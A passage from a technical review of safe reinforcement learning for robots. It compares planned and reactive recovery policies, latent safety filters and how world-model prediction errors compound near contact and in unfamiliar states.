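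The flexibility is limited because the team assumes that the constraint image resembles something in the world model's training data, and the projector needed 300 recordings with labelled object positions. Forbidding something the robot has never seen, such as a broken glass, would still require new recordings.

### What the hybrid gains

The strongest practical argument for the hybrid is that most of the computation happens before the robot starts. On the bag task, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found that predicting the next latent state for 30 candidate actions with the world model and then scoring the results took about 115 milliseconds, and that 50 actions exceeded the GPU's 48 GB of memory. Scoring 7,600 actions directly with the trained value function took under 10 milliseconds.

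Recovery RL's planner needs 20,000 predicted steps, which would take over a minute with this model at the measured rate of nearly 4 milliseconds per prediction. The robot makes 15 decisions per second, so it has 67 milliseconds for each one. A planner could use a smaller model, as Recovery RL's does, but the hybrid can use a large one because it does its long rollouts offline.

Nakamura and colleagues train the recovery policy entirely in a frozen model, so it also causes no new accidents while it learns. Recovery RL's reactive policy, by contrast, keeps learning on the robot. The model still needs recordings of failures, since the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict. The team had to spill sweets 150 times to get these recordings, but they could do so deliberately, with a person in control.

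### Errors that training builds in

Freezing the model also leaves the policy uncorrected when the model is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The car covered 0.75 m when the model predicted 0.5 m. The latent safety filter still estimated the car's position from the old speed, so it intervened too late and the car hit the obstacle.

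The problem also occurs when the environment doesn't change. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, with a world model trained on 3,000 recordings of the task. Ordinary learning errors shifted the boundary of the unsafe set, and in the case Cao and Bansal illustrate, the filter took over only after the vase had tilted too far to save. On a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, the same type of filter rescued many runs under familiar conditions but largely failed when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan.

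Such errors are hard to detect from the value function alone. One existing method raises the filter's threshold when the value function disagrees with its own training target. In the slippery zone, that disagreement stayed at zero for several steps because the value and its target both came from the same wrong model. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one encoded from the next image, and use the lowest safety value among states within the recent error. This prevented many of the failures but raised the time per decision from about 18 to 40 milliseconds.

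Training can also prepare the filter for some of these errors. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) train the recovery policy against an adversary that picks the worst next state that is plausible under the model. In their example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the amount of oil, which the camera can't show, determines whether the egg flips. A filter that averages over the outcomes may allow a movement that works only with a well-oiled spatula. On a real arm, their robust filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* instead treats unfamiliar latent states as failures.

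A planner using the same wrong model would make some of the same mistakes, but it could use a corrected model immediately. Recovery RL retrains its planner's dynamics model after every episode, so once the car has driven through the slippery zone, plans in the next episode can account for the higher speed. The hybrid would have to update the model and then retrain the value function and recovery policy in it before its behaviour changed.

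## Can planning make up for errors in the safety critic?

In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their planner outperformed their reactive policy in two simulated block tasks, and they suggested that planning makes up for errors in the safety critic. Their experiments still seem to be the most direct comparison of the two methods, but the versions they tested differed in more than how they chose recovery actions.

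### The 2020 experiments

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran both recovery policies on six simulated tasks. In three, a point robot that was given its position had to reach a goal, past obstacles in two tasks and through a maze in the third. In the fourth, the robot had only camera images and the maze was shorter. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block out from among others, and tilting any block by 15 degrees or more counted as a violation. One of these two added a second arm that moved back and forth through the workspace, and touching it was also a violation.

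The other methods tested were a learner that ignored safety and five earlier methods that train a single policy on both reward and safety. Four of these used a safety critic pretrained on the same offline data as Recovery RL. The fifth subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward after each violation. Each method ran ten times on every task with different random seeds.

The score was a running ratio:

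(successes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1)

A method with 300 successes and 1 violation scores 150.5, and one with 300 successes and 3 violations scores about 75. A large difference in the ratio can therefore come from a few extra collisions in several hundred episodes.

Both recovery policies clearly beat all the earlier methods in the four navigation tasks, including the image maze. The earlier methods often completed these tasks about as many times, but with many more violations. In the two block tasks, the planner clearly beat the earlier methods, while the reactive policy did much worse than the planner. Without the moving arm, the planner had more successes and fewer violations than any earlier method. With the moving arm, at least one earlier method succeeded more often than Recovery RL, though less safely.

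Across the six tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Thananjeyan and colleagues reported 2 to 80 times in their earlier preprint, which used only three seeds. On the surgical arm, they compared Recovery RL with only two methods, the learner that ignored safety and one that adjusted a penalty on the critic's estimate. Recovery RL's ratio there was 3 times the next best with physical obstacles and 12 times with the invisible forbidden zone.

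### The planner's advantage was probably not on images

Thananjeyan and colleagues don't say directly what the robot observed in the block tasks, but it probably received positions. They list one visual task, the image maze, among their simulated tasks, and mention camera input only for that maze and the surgical arm. One figure caption refers to learning contact-rich tasks from images in simulation, which would fit the block tasks better than the maze. However, when they introduce the tasks, they present the block tasks as tests of contact-rich manipulation and the image maze as the test of vision-based control.

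If the robot did receive positions, the planner's clear wins came from the ensemble of five dynamics networks, not from the latent dynamics model. The latent model was used only in the image maze, where both recovery policies did well and Thananjeyan and colleagues didn't claim that the planner did better. They ran only the reactive policy on the surgical arm. Their hypothesis about planning therefore has no clear support from any task in which the robot saw only images.

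### Where the violations happened

For each task, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported the share of violations that occurred while the recovery policy was in control. In these cases, the critic had detected the danger but the robot crashed anyway. In the other cases, the critic had rated the task policy's last action as safe.

| Task | Reactive recovery | Planned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with known position | 83% | 86% |
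| Block task | 95% | 98% |
| Block task with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Image maze | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical arm with obstacles | 0% | Not run |

In the two navigation tasks with obstacles, there were almost no violations to classify.

In the block task, nearly all violations happened during recovery with either method, so dangers the critic missed can't explain the planner's advantage. The planner must have done better after the critic triggered recovery, either by choosing better actions or by having more time. The share of violations during recovery can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't depend on whether recovery began one step before the violation or six.

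The results on the moving arm support the hypothesis best. Out of every 100 violations with the reactive policy, 55 happened during recovery and 45 without an alarm. With the planner, 73% happened without an alarm. If the critic missed the same 45 violations with the planner, the planner's total was about 62, of which only 17 happened during recovery. The planner would then have prevented more than two thirds of the 55 recovery violations. The same shares could also mean that the planner prevented none of them and the critic missed many more, but the planner's much better ratio makes this unlikely.

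In the image maze, the difference between 72% and 58% is too small to interpret, since the standard errors are 16 and 6 points. The preprint reported 19% and 17% for the same maze with the same settings, and concluded that the critic was the bottleneck. The final version counts the image maze among the tasks where most violations occur during recovery. Better recovery actions could have prevented fewer than a fifth of the collisions if the preprint was right, but might have prevented more than half if the final version was. The paper doesn't explain the change, and the larger number of seeds may not account for all of it.

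The share was also 0% in the preprint's invisible-zone experiment on the surgical arm. A planner that takes over only when the critic predicts danger would not have been in control when those violations happened.

Thananjeyan and colleagues found the high shares in the other tasks encouraging. If the critic usually detects danger in time but the robot can't recover by itself, the warning could be used to call a human supervisor instead.

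### The planner also had more time

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount factor γ and the risk threshold separately for each recovery policy. If the critic is accurate and a collision is certain, these two numbers determine how many steps before the collision the recovery policy takes over.

| Task | Reactive: γ, threshold | Steps before impact | Planned: γ, threshold | Steps before impact |
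|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5 | 0.8, 0.3 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 3 | 0.65, 0.2 | 3 |
| Maze with known position | 0.5, 0.15 | 2 | 0.5, 0.15 | 2 |
| Image maze | 0.65, 0.1 | 5 | 0.6, 0.05 | 5 |
| Block task | 0.75, 0.25 | 4 | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 |
| Block task with moving arm | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 | 0.85, 0.25 | 8 |

(The paper prints the reactive policy's threshold in the image maze as "0, 1". This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.1, because the preprint has the same stray comma in five tasks and the earlier methods, which took over Recovery RL's settings, used 0.1 there.)

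The planner clearly outperformed the reactive policy only in the two block tasks, where it started two steps earlier. In all other tasks, both started at the same time. Starting two steps earlier can more than double how far an arm moves out of the way. If the arm can increase its sideways speed by 1 mm per step with each step, it moves 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 mm in four steps and 21 mm in six. The reactive policy might have prevented many of the same collisions with the planner's settings.

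Tuning each system separately is fair if the question is which complete system works better. If the reactive policy did better with an earlier alarm, tuning should have found that, though the paper doesn't list the settings the team tried for each system. But comparing the best versions doesn't show why one of them did better.

Planning may even make the earlier alarm usable. The value of a certain collision drops by 25% for each step further away with γ = 0.75, but by only 15% with γ = 0.85. The critic's output is therefore flatter at the higher γ, and small errors can more easily hide which action is better. This hurts a reactive policy, which learns from the critic's slope, more than a planner, which adds up many estimates. If planning does make the earlier alarm usable, the planner's advantage would be real and would depend partly on the extra time the alarm gives it.

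The planner may not have needed exact timing, since it worked across a range of thresholds in the block task once γ was fixed. Thananjeyan and colleagues didn't publish the same test for the reactive policy, so it is unknown how much an earlier alarm would have helped it.

The critics also differed. A critic trained with γ = 0.85 estimates a different quantity from one trained with 0.75, so it makes different errors. Both kept learning from the robot's own movements, which depended on the recovery policy, so they would have diverged during training even with identical settings.

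Another possible explanation, which involves neither time nor errors in the critic, is that the reactive network failed to find the actions the critic rated safest. The network learned while the critic was still changing, whereas the planner compared about 2,000 action sequences using the critic's current estimates. If so, a search over single actions with the same critic and no dynamics model might have done as well as the planner.

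### Later comparisons

Li and colleagues come closest to changing only how the robot chooses recovery actions. They tested simulated robot arms on four tasks that involve pushing or kicking an object. A failure was an object leaving the workspace or a collision with a wall or vase. Their alarm uses a world model to predict several steps of the task policy's behaviour and adds up the predicted violations, giving less weight to later ones.

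They then changed one part at a time. One version kept the reactive recovery policy but replaced the alarm with Recovery RL's safety critic. Another kept the alarm but replaced the reactive policy with a planner that samples action sequences in the world model. The table gives the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of further training.

| Task | Reactive recovery, world-model alarm | Reactive recovery, Recovery RL critic as alarm | Planned recovery, world-model alarm |
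|---|---|---|---|
| Push within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The planner had more failures than the reactive policy in all four tasks, by 130% with the rolling ball and by 11% to 17% in the other three. The difference is clear for the ball and the wall, but in the remaining two tasks it is smaller than the variation between runs.

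This is evidence against planning, but the conditions favoured the reactive policy, which had learned from 120 recordings of successful recoveries that the planner didn't use. Unlike Recovery RL's planner, this planner also used predicted reward to choose among plans whose predicted risk was low enough. None of these tasks used images as input. The planner took its risk estimates from the same world model that raised the alarm, so the experiment doesn't show whether planning can correct a separate critic's errors.

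The middle column is more favourable to learned models. With the same recovery policy, replacing the world-model alarm with Recovery RL's critic raised failures by 14% to 92%, though some of that gap may come from one alarm starting recovery earlier. Still, the model was more useful for deciding when to intervene than for choosing what to do. Missed alarms were also the problem on the surgical arm.

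If two controllers start from the same dangerous states, timing can't favour either one. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) compared controllers this way from 294 states in which a simulated car had lost control, for example by skidding, without using an alarm or a safety critic. A reactive network trained first to race and then to recover regained control more often than either a planner that used MPC or a reactive network trained only on recovery.

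The controllers knew the car's exact state, and the researchers wrote the vehicle model by hand, so the result is weak evidence about image-based control. One MPC controller's loss also doesn't show that all planners would lose. But the difference between the two reactive networks shows how much a reactive policy can depend on its training, so training may explain why Recovery RL's reactive policy did badly in the block tasks.

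Isil Dillig and co-authors at the University of Texas at Austin developed Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding, which replaces a fixed backup policy with a planner that looks for safe recovery actions that also make progress on the task. The fixed policy already guaranteed safety, and they added the planner to get more of the task done, so comparing the two can't show whether planning prevents crashes when a critic is wrong.

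*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changed the critic instead, comparing three. The best had learned the risk of actions under a policy that explores. The robot's true distance from the nearest obstacle, which a robot wouldn't normally know, came second, and a critic learned from a policy that minimizes risk came last. The paper explains that distance came second because it rates only the state, not the action. An experiment on recovery therefore can't simply use the true distance as its perfect critic.

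### How to settle the question

The simplest useful experiment would repeat the block task with each recovery policy under both pairs of settings, 0.75 with 0.25 and 0.85 with 0.35. Thananjeyan and colleagues have published results for two of these four combinations. If the planner did better with both pairs, its earlier start could not explain the result. If the reactive policy did as well as the planner when both used the planner's settings, the extra time from starting earlier would be the likely explanation.

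This would still leave each method with its own critic. A stricter experiment would freeze everything except the choice of recovery action, and use camera images:

1. Train one encoder, dynamics model, task policy and critic on the same recordings, then freeze them.
2. Run the task policy in simulation and save the simulator's complete state each time the critic first rejects an action.
3. Use the simulator to search for an escape from each saved state, and discard the states where it finds none.
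4. Start every recovery method from each remaining state, run it for the same number of steps and count the violations.

The third step removes the alarms that came too late for any method. Nakamura and colleagues selected starting states for their simulated car in a similar way. Mootz and colleagues also gave every safety filter the same starts, goals and block positions. Their results show why it helps to record the cause of each violation. The filter with its own safety encoder prevented most contacts and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter, but its episodes ended at a wall more often than those of the other filters.

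Four recovery methods would be enough to separate the explanations:

| Method | Uses a model? | What a better result than the row above would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive network | No | – |
| Search over single actions, scored by the critic | No | The network had not found the critic's safest actions |
| Planner with the learned latent model | Yes | Looking several steps ahead helps |
| Planner with the simulator as its model | Yes, an exact one | Errors in the learned model cost safety |

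To test whether planning makes up for the critic's errors, experimenters would also have to control those errors. They could train a reference critic on the outcomes of many simulated rollouts from each state and action. The rollouts would all have to follow the same policy after the first action, because the risk of an action depends on what the robot does next. The experimenters could then add random errors to this critic, independent from one state to the next, or make it miss obstacles of one colour.

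If Thananjeyan and colleagues are right, the planner should do only slightly better than the single-action search when both use the reference critic, and its advantage should grow as the random errors get larger. With the colour-blind critic, the advantage should mostly disappear because the critic makes the same mistake at every predicted step. If the advantage stays the same whatever the errors, it would have some other cause.

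Starting both methods from the same states also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 250 states, both methods crash from 20, only the reactive network crashes from 30 and only the planner crashes from 10. The comparison depends on the 40 states where the results differ. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The experimenters would still have to repeat the whole procedure with several independently trained critics and models, because one critic's errors might favor one method by chance.

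Researchers could also repeat the test from the states two steps before and two steps after each alarm, to measure how many crashes two extra steps of warning prevent for each method. The 2020 comparison doesn't include this figure.

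## What happens to a recovery plan when predictions drift

An earlier warning helps a planner only if the planner's predictions stay accurate that far ahead. In a ten-step recovery plan, only the first prediction starts from a real camera image, and the other nine start from states the model has predicted.

### How a small error grows

Suppose the dynamics model mispredicts any single step by at most e, measured as a distance between latent states. Suppose also that the true dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, meaning that two latent states a distance x apart are at most L · x apart after the same action. The robot and the model start from the same latent state and follow the same fixed actions, and d_k is the distance between the real and predicted states after k steps.

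On the next step, the model makes a new error of at most e, and the dynamics stretch the old gap to at most L · d_k, so

d_(k+1) ≤ e + L · d_k

The gap starts at 0, so it is at most e after one step, e + L·e after two, and e + L·e + L²·e after three. After H steps the sum is

d_H ≤ e · (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

or e · H if L is exactly 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave an early bound of this kind for models that predict a range of outcomes, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states it for latent rollouts. The table gives the bound for e = 0.05.

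| Sensitivity L | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.3 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 8.4 |

With L = 0.8, old errors fade and the gap never exceeds 0.25. With L = 1.3, the bound on the gap is more than 40 times as large at 15 steps as at three.

A gap of 2.1 is hard to interpret by itself because latent distances have no units. Suppose the latent states of an arm just touching an obstacle and an arm just clear of it are 0.5 apart. With L = 1.3, the bound is 0.45 after five steps and 0.64 after six, so beyond five steps a plan that looks clear may end in contact. Thananjeyan and colleagues' planner looks ten steps ahead in the image maze, whereas LS3 worked best with three in the pushing task. The latent safety filter for the simulated car trains on rollouts of up to 25 steps, which is reasonable if position errors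 on open ground stay about the same size, but with L = 1.3 the bound would exceed 100.

The bound describes the worst case. Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so the actual gap is often much smaller. But e has to hold at every state the rollout visits, including predicted states that don't appear in any recording. A model with an error of 0.05 on recordings can have a much larger error at those states, and the table's figures then no longer apply.

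*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the growth of prediction error depends on the sensitivity of the true dynamics or of the learned model, whichever is smaller. Designers can therefore slow this growth by making the learned model smooth. But if the real dynamics change abruptly, a smooth model predicts that step badly, which raises the one-step error e.

Training can also reduce drift. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) used a model that predicts the state several steps ahead without predicting the states in between. For a ten-step horizon, one term in its bound on the error of the estimated reward fell from 45 units to 9, but another term didn't improve. Recent models often keep the one-step form and train it on longer rollouts. *Pixels to Proofs* feeds the model's predictions back into it for five steps during training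 and penalizes the error at each one. In a simulated reaching task, the planner succeeded in 84% of runs with this model and 25% with one trained on single steps.

### Why drift is worst near danger

Contact raises L because it turns a small difference in position into a large difference in outcome. Suppose a robot's finger moves 10 mm towards the edge of a block and pushes it by up to 10 mm. If the finger had started 1 mm further to the left, it would have slid past without moving the block. The 1 mm difference has grown to about 10 mm, so L is about 10 for that step.

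A single contact can ruin a plan. Each step multiplies the existing gap between predicted and actual states by at most L and adds an error of at most e. With e = 0.05 and L = 1, the gap after four steps is at most 0.20. If the finger makes contact on the fifth step, where L = 10, the bound rises to 2.05. It reaches 2.30 by the tenth step if L returns to 1 after contact, compared with 0.50 if there is no contact.

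Occlusion can make L even larger. When a gripper hides a block, the image can look almost the same whether the block is standing or tipping, but a moment later the images differ completely. In the extreme case, as with the opaque bottle of rice, one latent state has several possible successors, and the bound doesn't apply because it assumes that each action in each state has a single outcome.

Deformable objects add another problem, because a small change at one point can alter the whole object's shape. In the rope task in *Pixels to Proofs*, two arms hold the ends, and small errors by either arm can change the rope's final shape considerably. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, also warn that a model can generate convincing images of the future while losing track of contact or making objects vanish.

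Recovery starts in states that are rare in the data, because most recordings show a robot that is not about to crash. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* tested this with a simulated car, using 1,000 recordings of careful driving and a varying number of random drives. With 50 random drives, only 1.5% of the recorded states were unsafe, meaning the car had hit the obstacle or could no longer avoid it. A plain latent safety filter then had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) of 84%. With 500 random drives, 8.9% of the states were unsafe and the balanced accuracy was 97%.

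### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Drift does more damage when a planner selects plans by their predicted results. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true total risk of 1.0, and the planner's scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The lowest of 1,000 such errors averages about −3.2s. With s = 0.1, the planner chooses a plan with a score of about 0.68, although its true risk is 1.0.

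Searching fewer plans helps only a little. The model underestimates the chosen plan's risk by about 2.5s with 100 plans and 3.9s with 10,000, where s is the standard deviation of its errors in predicting risk. Halving s halves the underestimate, so a more accurate model helps much more.

The effect is worse when some plans lead into unfamiliar states. Suppose 500 plans stay in familiar states, each with a true risk of 1.0 and s = 0.05, and another 500 enter unfamiliar states, each with a true risk of 1.5 and s = 0.3. The lowest predicted risk is about 1.0 − 3.04 · 0.05 = 0.85 among the familiar plans and about 1.5 − 3.04 · 0.3 = 0.59 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner therefore chooses an unfamiliar plan, which is 50% riskier, because the model's prediction errors are larger in unfamiliar states.

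This is called model exploitation, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists short rollouts and uncertainty estimates as common defences. Similar plans share much of their prediction error, so a search over 2,000 plans has fewer than 2,000 independent chances to find a model error. But CEM narrows its search with each round, so it can also settle on an error shared by a group of plans.

A latent safety filter has the same weakness, because training a recovery policy inside the model is also a search for low predicted risk. Wang and colleagues point out that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank policies but unsafe to use for improving them.

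A stronger search doesn't always give worse results. In the reaching task in *Pixels to Proofs*, a planner that followed the model's gradient succeeded in 84% of runs, while CEM succeeded in 57% with the same model. Sun and Song, by contrast, had found that direct optimization by gradient descent did worst. The five-step training may explain the difference, if it gave the reaching model fewer errors to exploit.

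### An escape that does not exist

In an example from the uncertainty-aware filter's paper, a simulated car has to avoid a round obstacle and a rectangular forbidden zone, but no training recording shows the car entering the rectangle. When the imagined car drives in, the model's next predictions put it safely outside. A model trained only on familiar scenes tends to predict familiar scenes, even for actions it has never seen.

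A planner that sums predicted risk assigns a low total to a route through the rectangle. A latent safety filter learns the same mistake during training. Its value function tracks the lowest safety margin along the path, but that margin never turns negative if the model never predicts the failure. The recovery policy may then learn to use the rectangle as an escape route.

A safety critic trained without a model can also rate a dangerous action as a safe escape, such as the hard move left between two obstacles, and training then spreads the error to earlier states. Suppose the critic gives an unrecorded action at the edge of the rectangle a risk of 0.02 when the true value is 1. With γ = 0.6, the target one step earlier is 0.012 instead of 0.6, and the next update carries the error back another step.

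The model's mistake is easier to catch than the critic's, because the car moves only 5 cm per step and cannot jump out of the rectangle. The car can also compare each predicted latent state with the next real one. It has no similar way to check a critic's estimate of 0.02 until it has crashed or escaped.

### A prediction that matches no real image

A rollout can also produce a latent state that the encoder would never output for a real image. Suppose a tipping block falls left half the time and right the other half. A model that makes a single prediction and minimizes squared error outputs the average of the two results. That average matches no real image, so the critic has never been trained on it and its rating of that state is unreliable. The planner in Thananjeyan and colleagues' image maze uses a single-prediction model, so it could have this problem in tasks with uncertain contact.

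Reactive policies have a clear advantage here because they take only real frames as input at run time, so they avoid prediction drift. Frames can still be unfamiliar, for example because of new lighting, but that affects a planner's encoder too.

Checking whether a predicted latent state looks familiar does not catch every error. The imagined car that jumped out of the rectangle ended in a state that looked normal. In a simulated test where the recordings contained no failures, a filter that checked only the latent state recognized 56% of unsafe states. Checking whether the state and action together were familiar raised this to 87%, and the method the team eventually chose reached 95%.

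### A classifier trained on real images but used on predicted ones

*Pixels to Proofs* trains its constraint classifier on encoded images of scenes that a simulator labels as safe or unsafe, but applies it to predicted latent states during planning. LS3 also trains its classifiers on encoded images and then applies them to predictions.

Suppose positive scores mean safe, and the classifier gives −0.2 to a real image of a rope hanging slightly too low. If error in the model's prediction raises the score by 0.3, the classifier outputs +0.1 and the planner accepts the plan. The planner can therefore accept a plan that leads to a collision even if the classifier labels every real image correctly.

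A reactive policy's critic scores real frames both in training and on the robot, so it doesn't have this mismatch, but it still has to score unfamiliar actions.

One remedy would be to add predicted latent states to the classifier's training data, each labelled according to the real image from the same moment. The classifier would then learn to tolerate typical prediction errors, but it might still fail on the plans a search selects, since their errors are not typical.

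### What replanning repairs

Each time the planner starts again from a new image, the accumulated prediction error returns to zero, so an error of 2.1 at the end of a ten-step plan never enters the robot's estimate of where it is now. Replanning also corrects for random disturbances, such as a small slip.

Replanning from each new image doesn't correct a model that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a robot is three steps from a wall and can either turn, which takes three steps, or brake. The model predicts that braking takes two steps, but on this floor it takes four. The planner chooses to brake. One step later, the new image shows that the robot is moving faster than predicted, but it is too late to turn, so the robot hits the wall even though the planner now has an accurate estimate of its position.

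A planner on the surgical arm would make only about five decisions before a collision, and replanning helps little if the first decision removes the remaining options.

*Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) tested a robot arm on the Tower of Hanoi, which requires moving a stack of disks between rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, the puzzle takes at least 15 moves. One method in the comparison was V-JEPA 2-AC, a large video-trained world model that plans with CEM and replans after every action. It made no progress even on a one-move task, because lifting a disk doesn't immediately make the scene look more like the goal. Given six intermediate images per move, it reached 94% on the single move but only 27% on the full puzzle.

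### Planning over recorded states

Xu and colleagues avoid long rollouts by replacing the continuous latent space with a small set of states, each taken from a recorded image. They first train a controller that moves the robot from one latent state to a nearby target. They roll this controller forward in a latent dynamics model to estimate how many calls it needs to reach each target. They use these estimates to choose the set so that the controller can reach at least one of its states from any state in the data. A second network predicts which states in the set can follow each other state, and the planner searches for the shortest path to the goal.

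Every state on the path therefore matches a real image, which rules out the impossible averages described above. For the real puzzle, the predictor also labels transitions that the recordings don't contain as "rejected". The planner ignores these transitions, so it is less likely to choose an escape that exists only in its predictions. The controller continually reads new images and corrects small deviations on the way to each target.

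On the real puzzle, the method achieved 100% task progress over 18 runs after learning from short recorded moves. Two large policies trained on similar short sequences reached 5% and 3%. In simulation, choosing the set of states by how quickly the controller could reach them gave a peak success rate of about 90%, compared with 40% with plain latent distance.

Errors can still add up along the path. If each predicted transition were correct 99% of the time, independently of the others, a path of 50 transitions would be entirely correct only 61% of the time. Feedback can't help if the next target is unreachable. The reachability estimates also come from rollouts in a learned model, though only over a limited number of steps.

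These results provide little evidence about recovery, because the planner made only one plan per episode. The team leaves recovery from larger disturbances to future work. The search also had no safety constraints. These would be easy to add, because a classifier trained on real images could rate each state in the set without having to rate predicted states. But the classifier would not check what the controller does between two states.

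### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

The uncertainty-aware filter extends the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues. It treats an action as a failure if the model's prediction for it is too uncertain.

To measure uncertainty, the team trained five extra networks (ten for the car), each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same recordings as the world model, which stays frozen, but start from different random weights. Their predictions agree on familiar transitions but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, where the networks have to extrapolate.

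The difference between the networks' means is not enough, because some outcomes are random however much data the model has. The team therefore uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the spread of the pooled predictions minus the average spread of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks predict a single number with means 0 and 4. If both have a variance of 1, the divergence is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If both have a variance of 16, it is 0.12, because each network already predicts a wide range of results.

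The team sets the filter's threshold for this measure by conformal prediction. For the block task described below, they held out 100 recordings, found the 95th percentile of the uncertainties in each, and used the 96th smallest of those 100 values as the threshold. There is then at least a 95% probability that, in a new recording of the same kind, at least 95% of the transitions will have an uncertainty below the threshold.

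This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar transitions, but not how many unfamiliar ones the filter misses, which matters more for safety. In the simulated test without recorded failures, raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognized from 95% to 43%.

The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ · (threshold − uncertainty) }

where ℓ is the classifier's margin and κ a positive scaling factor. Suppose the imagined car enters the rectangle with an uncertainty of 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and κ is 1. The margin there is −0.4, whatever the classifier outputs. The imagined jump to safety afterwards can't raise the path's value above that. A planner that adds up risk over all steps would need an extra rule to get the same effect.

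The team tested the car with the 1,000 careful recordings and 50 random ones. The plain filter classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and the uncertainty-aware filter 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car facing the obstacle, the plain recovery policy stayed safe 63% of the time and the new one 82%. Over all the safe starting positions, the two policies did almost equally well (98% and 97%). However, the team used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the recorded area, where escaping is safe but unfamiliar, and a robot with only images couldn't do this.

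The harder test was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The team trained on 3,000 simulated recordings and tested each method from 1,000 random starting positions. Two of the filters in the table use a conservative loss, like Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic. One learned only from recorded transitions, and the other also learned from imagined ones.

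| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Didn't finish | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Conservative, recorded data only | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Conservative, with imagined data | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

The uncertainty-aware filter had a third fewer failures than the plain one, but it intervened five times as often and left more runs unfinished. With a task policy trained by imitation, the plain filter raised failures from 44% to 51%. The uncertainty-aware filter cut failures to 15%, but 28% of runs didn't finish, compared with 4% without a filter.

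The conservative filter without imagined data is the closest thing here to a model-free counterpart. It used the same latent states but no rollouts, and it failed slightly more often than the plain latent filter, so leaving out the rollouts didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar actions. The conservative loss also distorts the estimates, so zero no longer separates safe from unsafe states, and the team needed extra data to choose a new threshold. These results come from one simulated task, so they may not show how model-free critics compare in general.

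A real Franka arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in a collapse. The team then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower fall. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter, but in only 8% with the uncertainty-aware one. A fixed sequence of bad actions is an easier test than a policy that responds to the filter, but the difference is very large.

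If even the recovery policy's action exceeds the uncertainty threshold, the filter halts the robot, which then asks for help. In the Jenga task, the arm kept working when the team changed the colour of the target block and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

A model can mispredict a transition even when it resembles the training data. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the five networks would probably all predict the dry-road speed, because they were trained on the same dry-road recordings and the change isn't visible to the camera. The estimated uncertainty would therefore stay low while the car slid into the obstacle.

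### Planning with a margin for error

*Pixels to Proofs* keeps the planner but adds a margin for prediction errors. In a cube task and a rope task, its encoder compresses each image to 12 numbers. The planner adds the change in those numbers since the last frame, so each state has 24 numbers.

The team first measured the model's one-step errors on tens of thousands of transitions and fitted an ellipsoid to them, so the error allowance can be larger in directions where the model is less accurate. Conformal prediction then sets the ellipsoid's size. If a ten-step plan may leave its predicted bounds with a probability of 10%, each step is allowed 1%, so the ellipsoid has to contain 99% of the errors.

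The planner carries these ellipsoids forward through the plan to obtain a tube, the set of latent states that the robot might reach at each step. It also plans how to correct deviations, which keeps the tube narrow, whereas a fixed sequence of actions would let it widen at every step. If the corrections lower the effective sensitivity from 1.3 to 0.8, the ten-step bound for e = 0.05 falls from 2.1 to 0.22.

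Every state in the tube has to satisfy the constraint. Suppose the classifier needs a score of at least 0.1 to call a state safe, and states in the tube at step five could score up to 0.3 lower than the predicted state. The planner then accepts only plans with a predicted score of at least 0.4 at that step. It rejects a plan with a predicted score of 0.3, even if that plan is actually safe. The planner becomes more cautious as the prediction errors grow.

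With the chosen probability, the theorem guarantees that the real latent states and actions stay inside the tube for the length of one plan, which is five or ten steps. It relies on several assumptions:

- The errors while the robot runs have to come from the same distribution as the errors in the calibration data.
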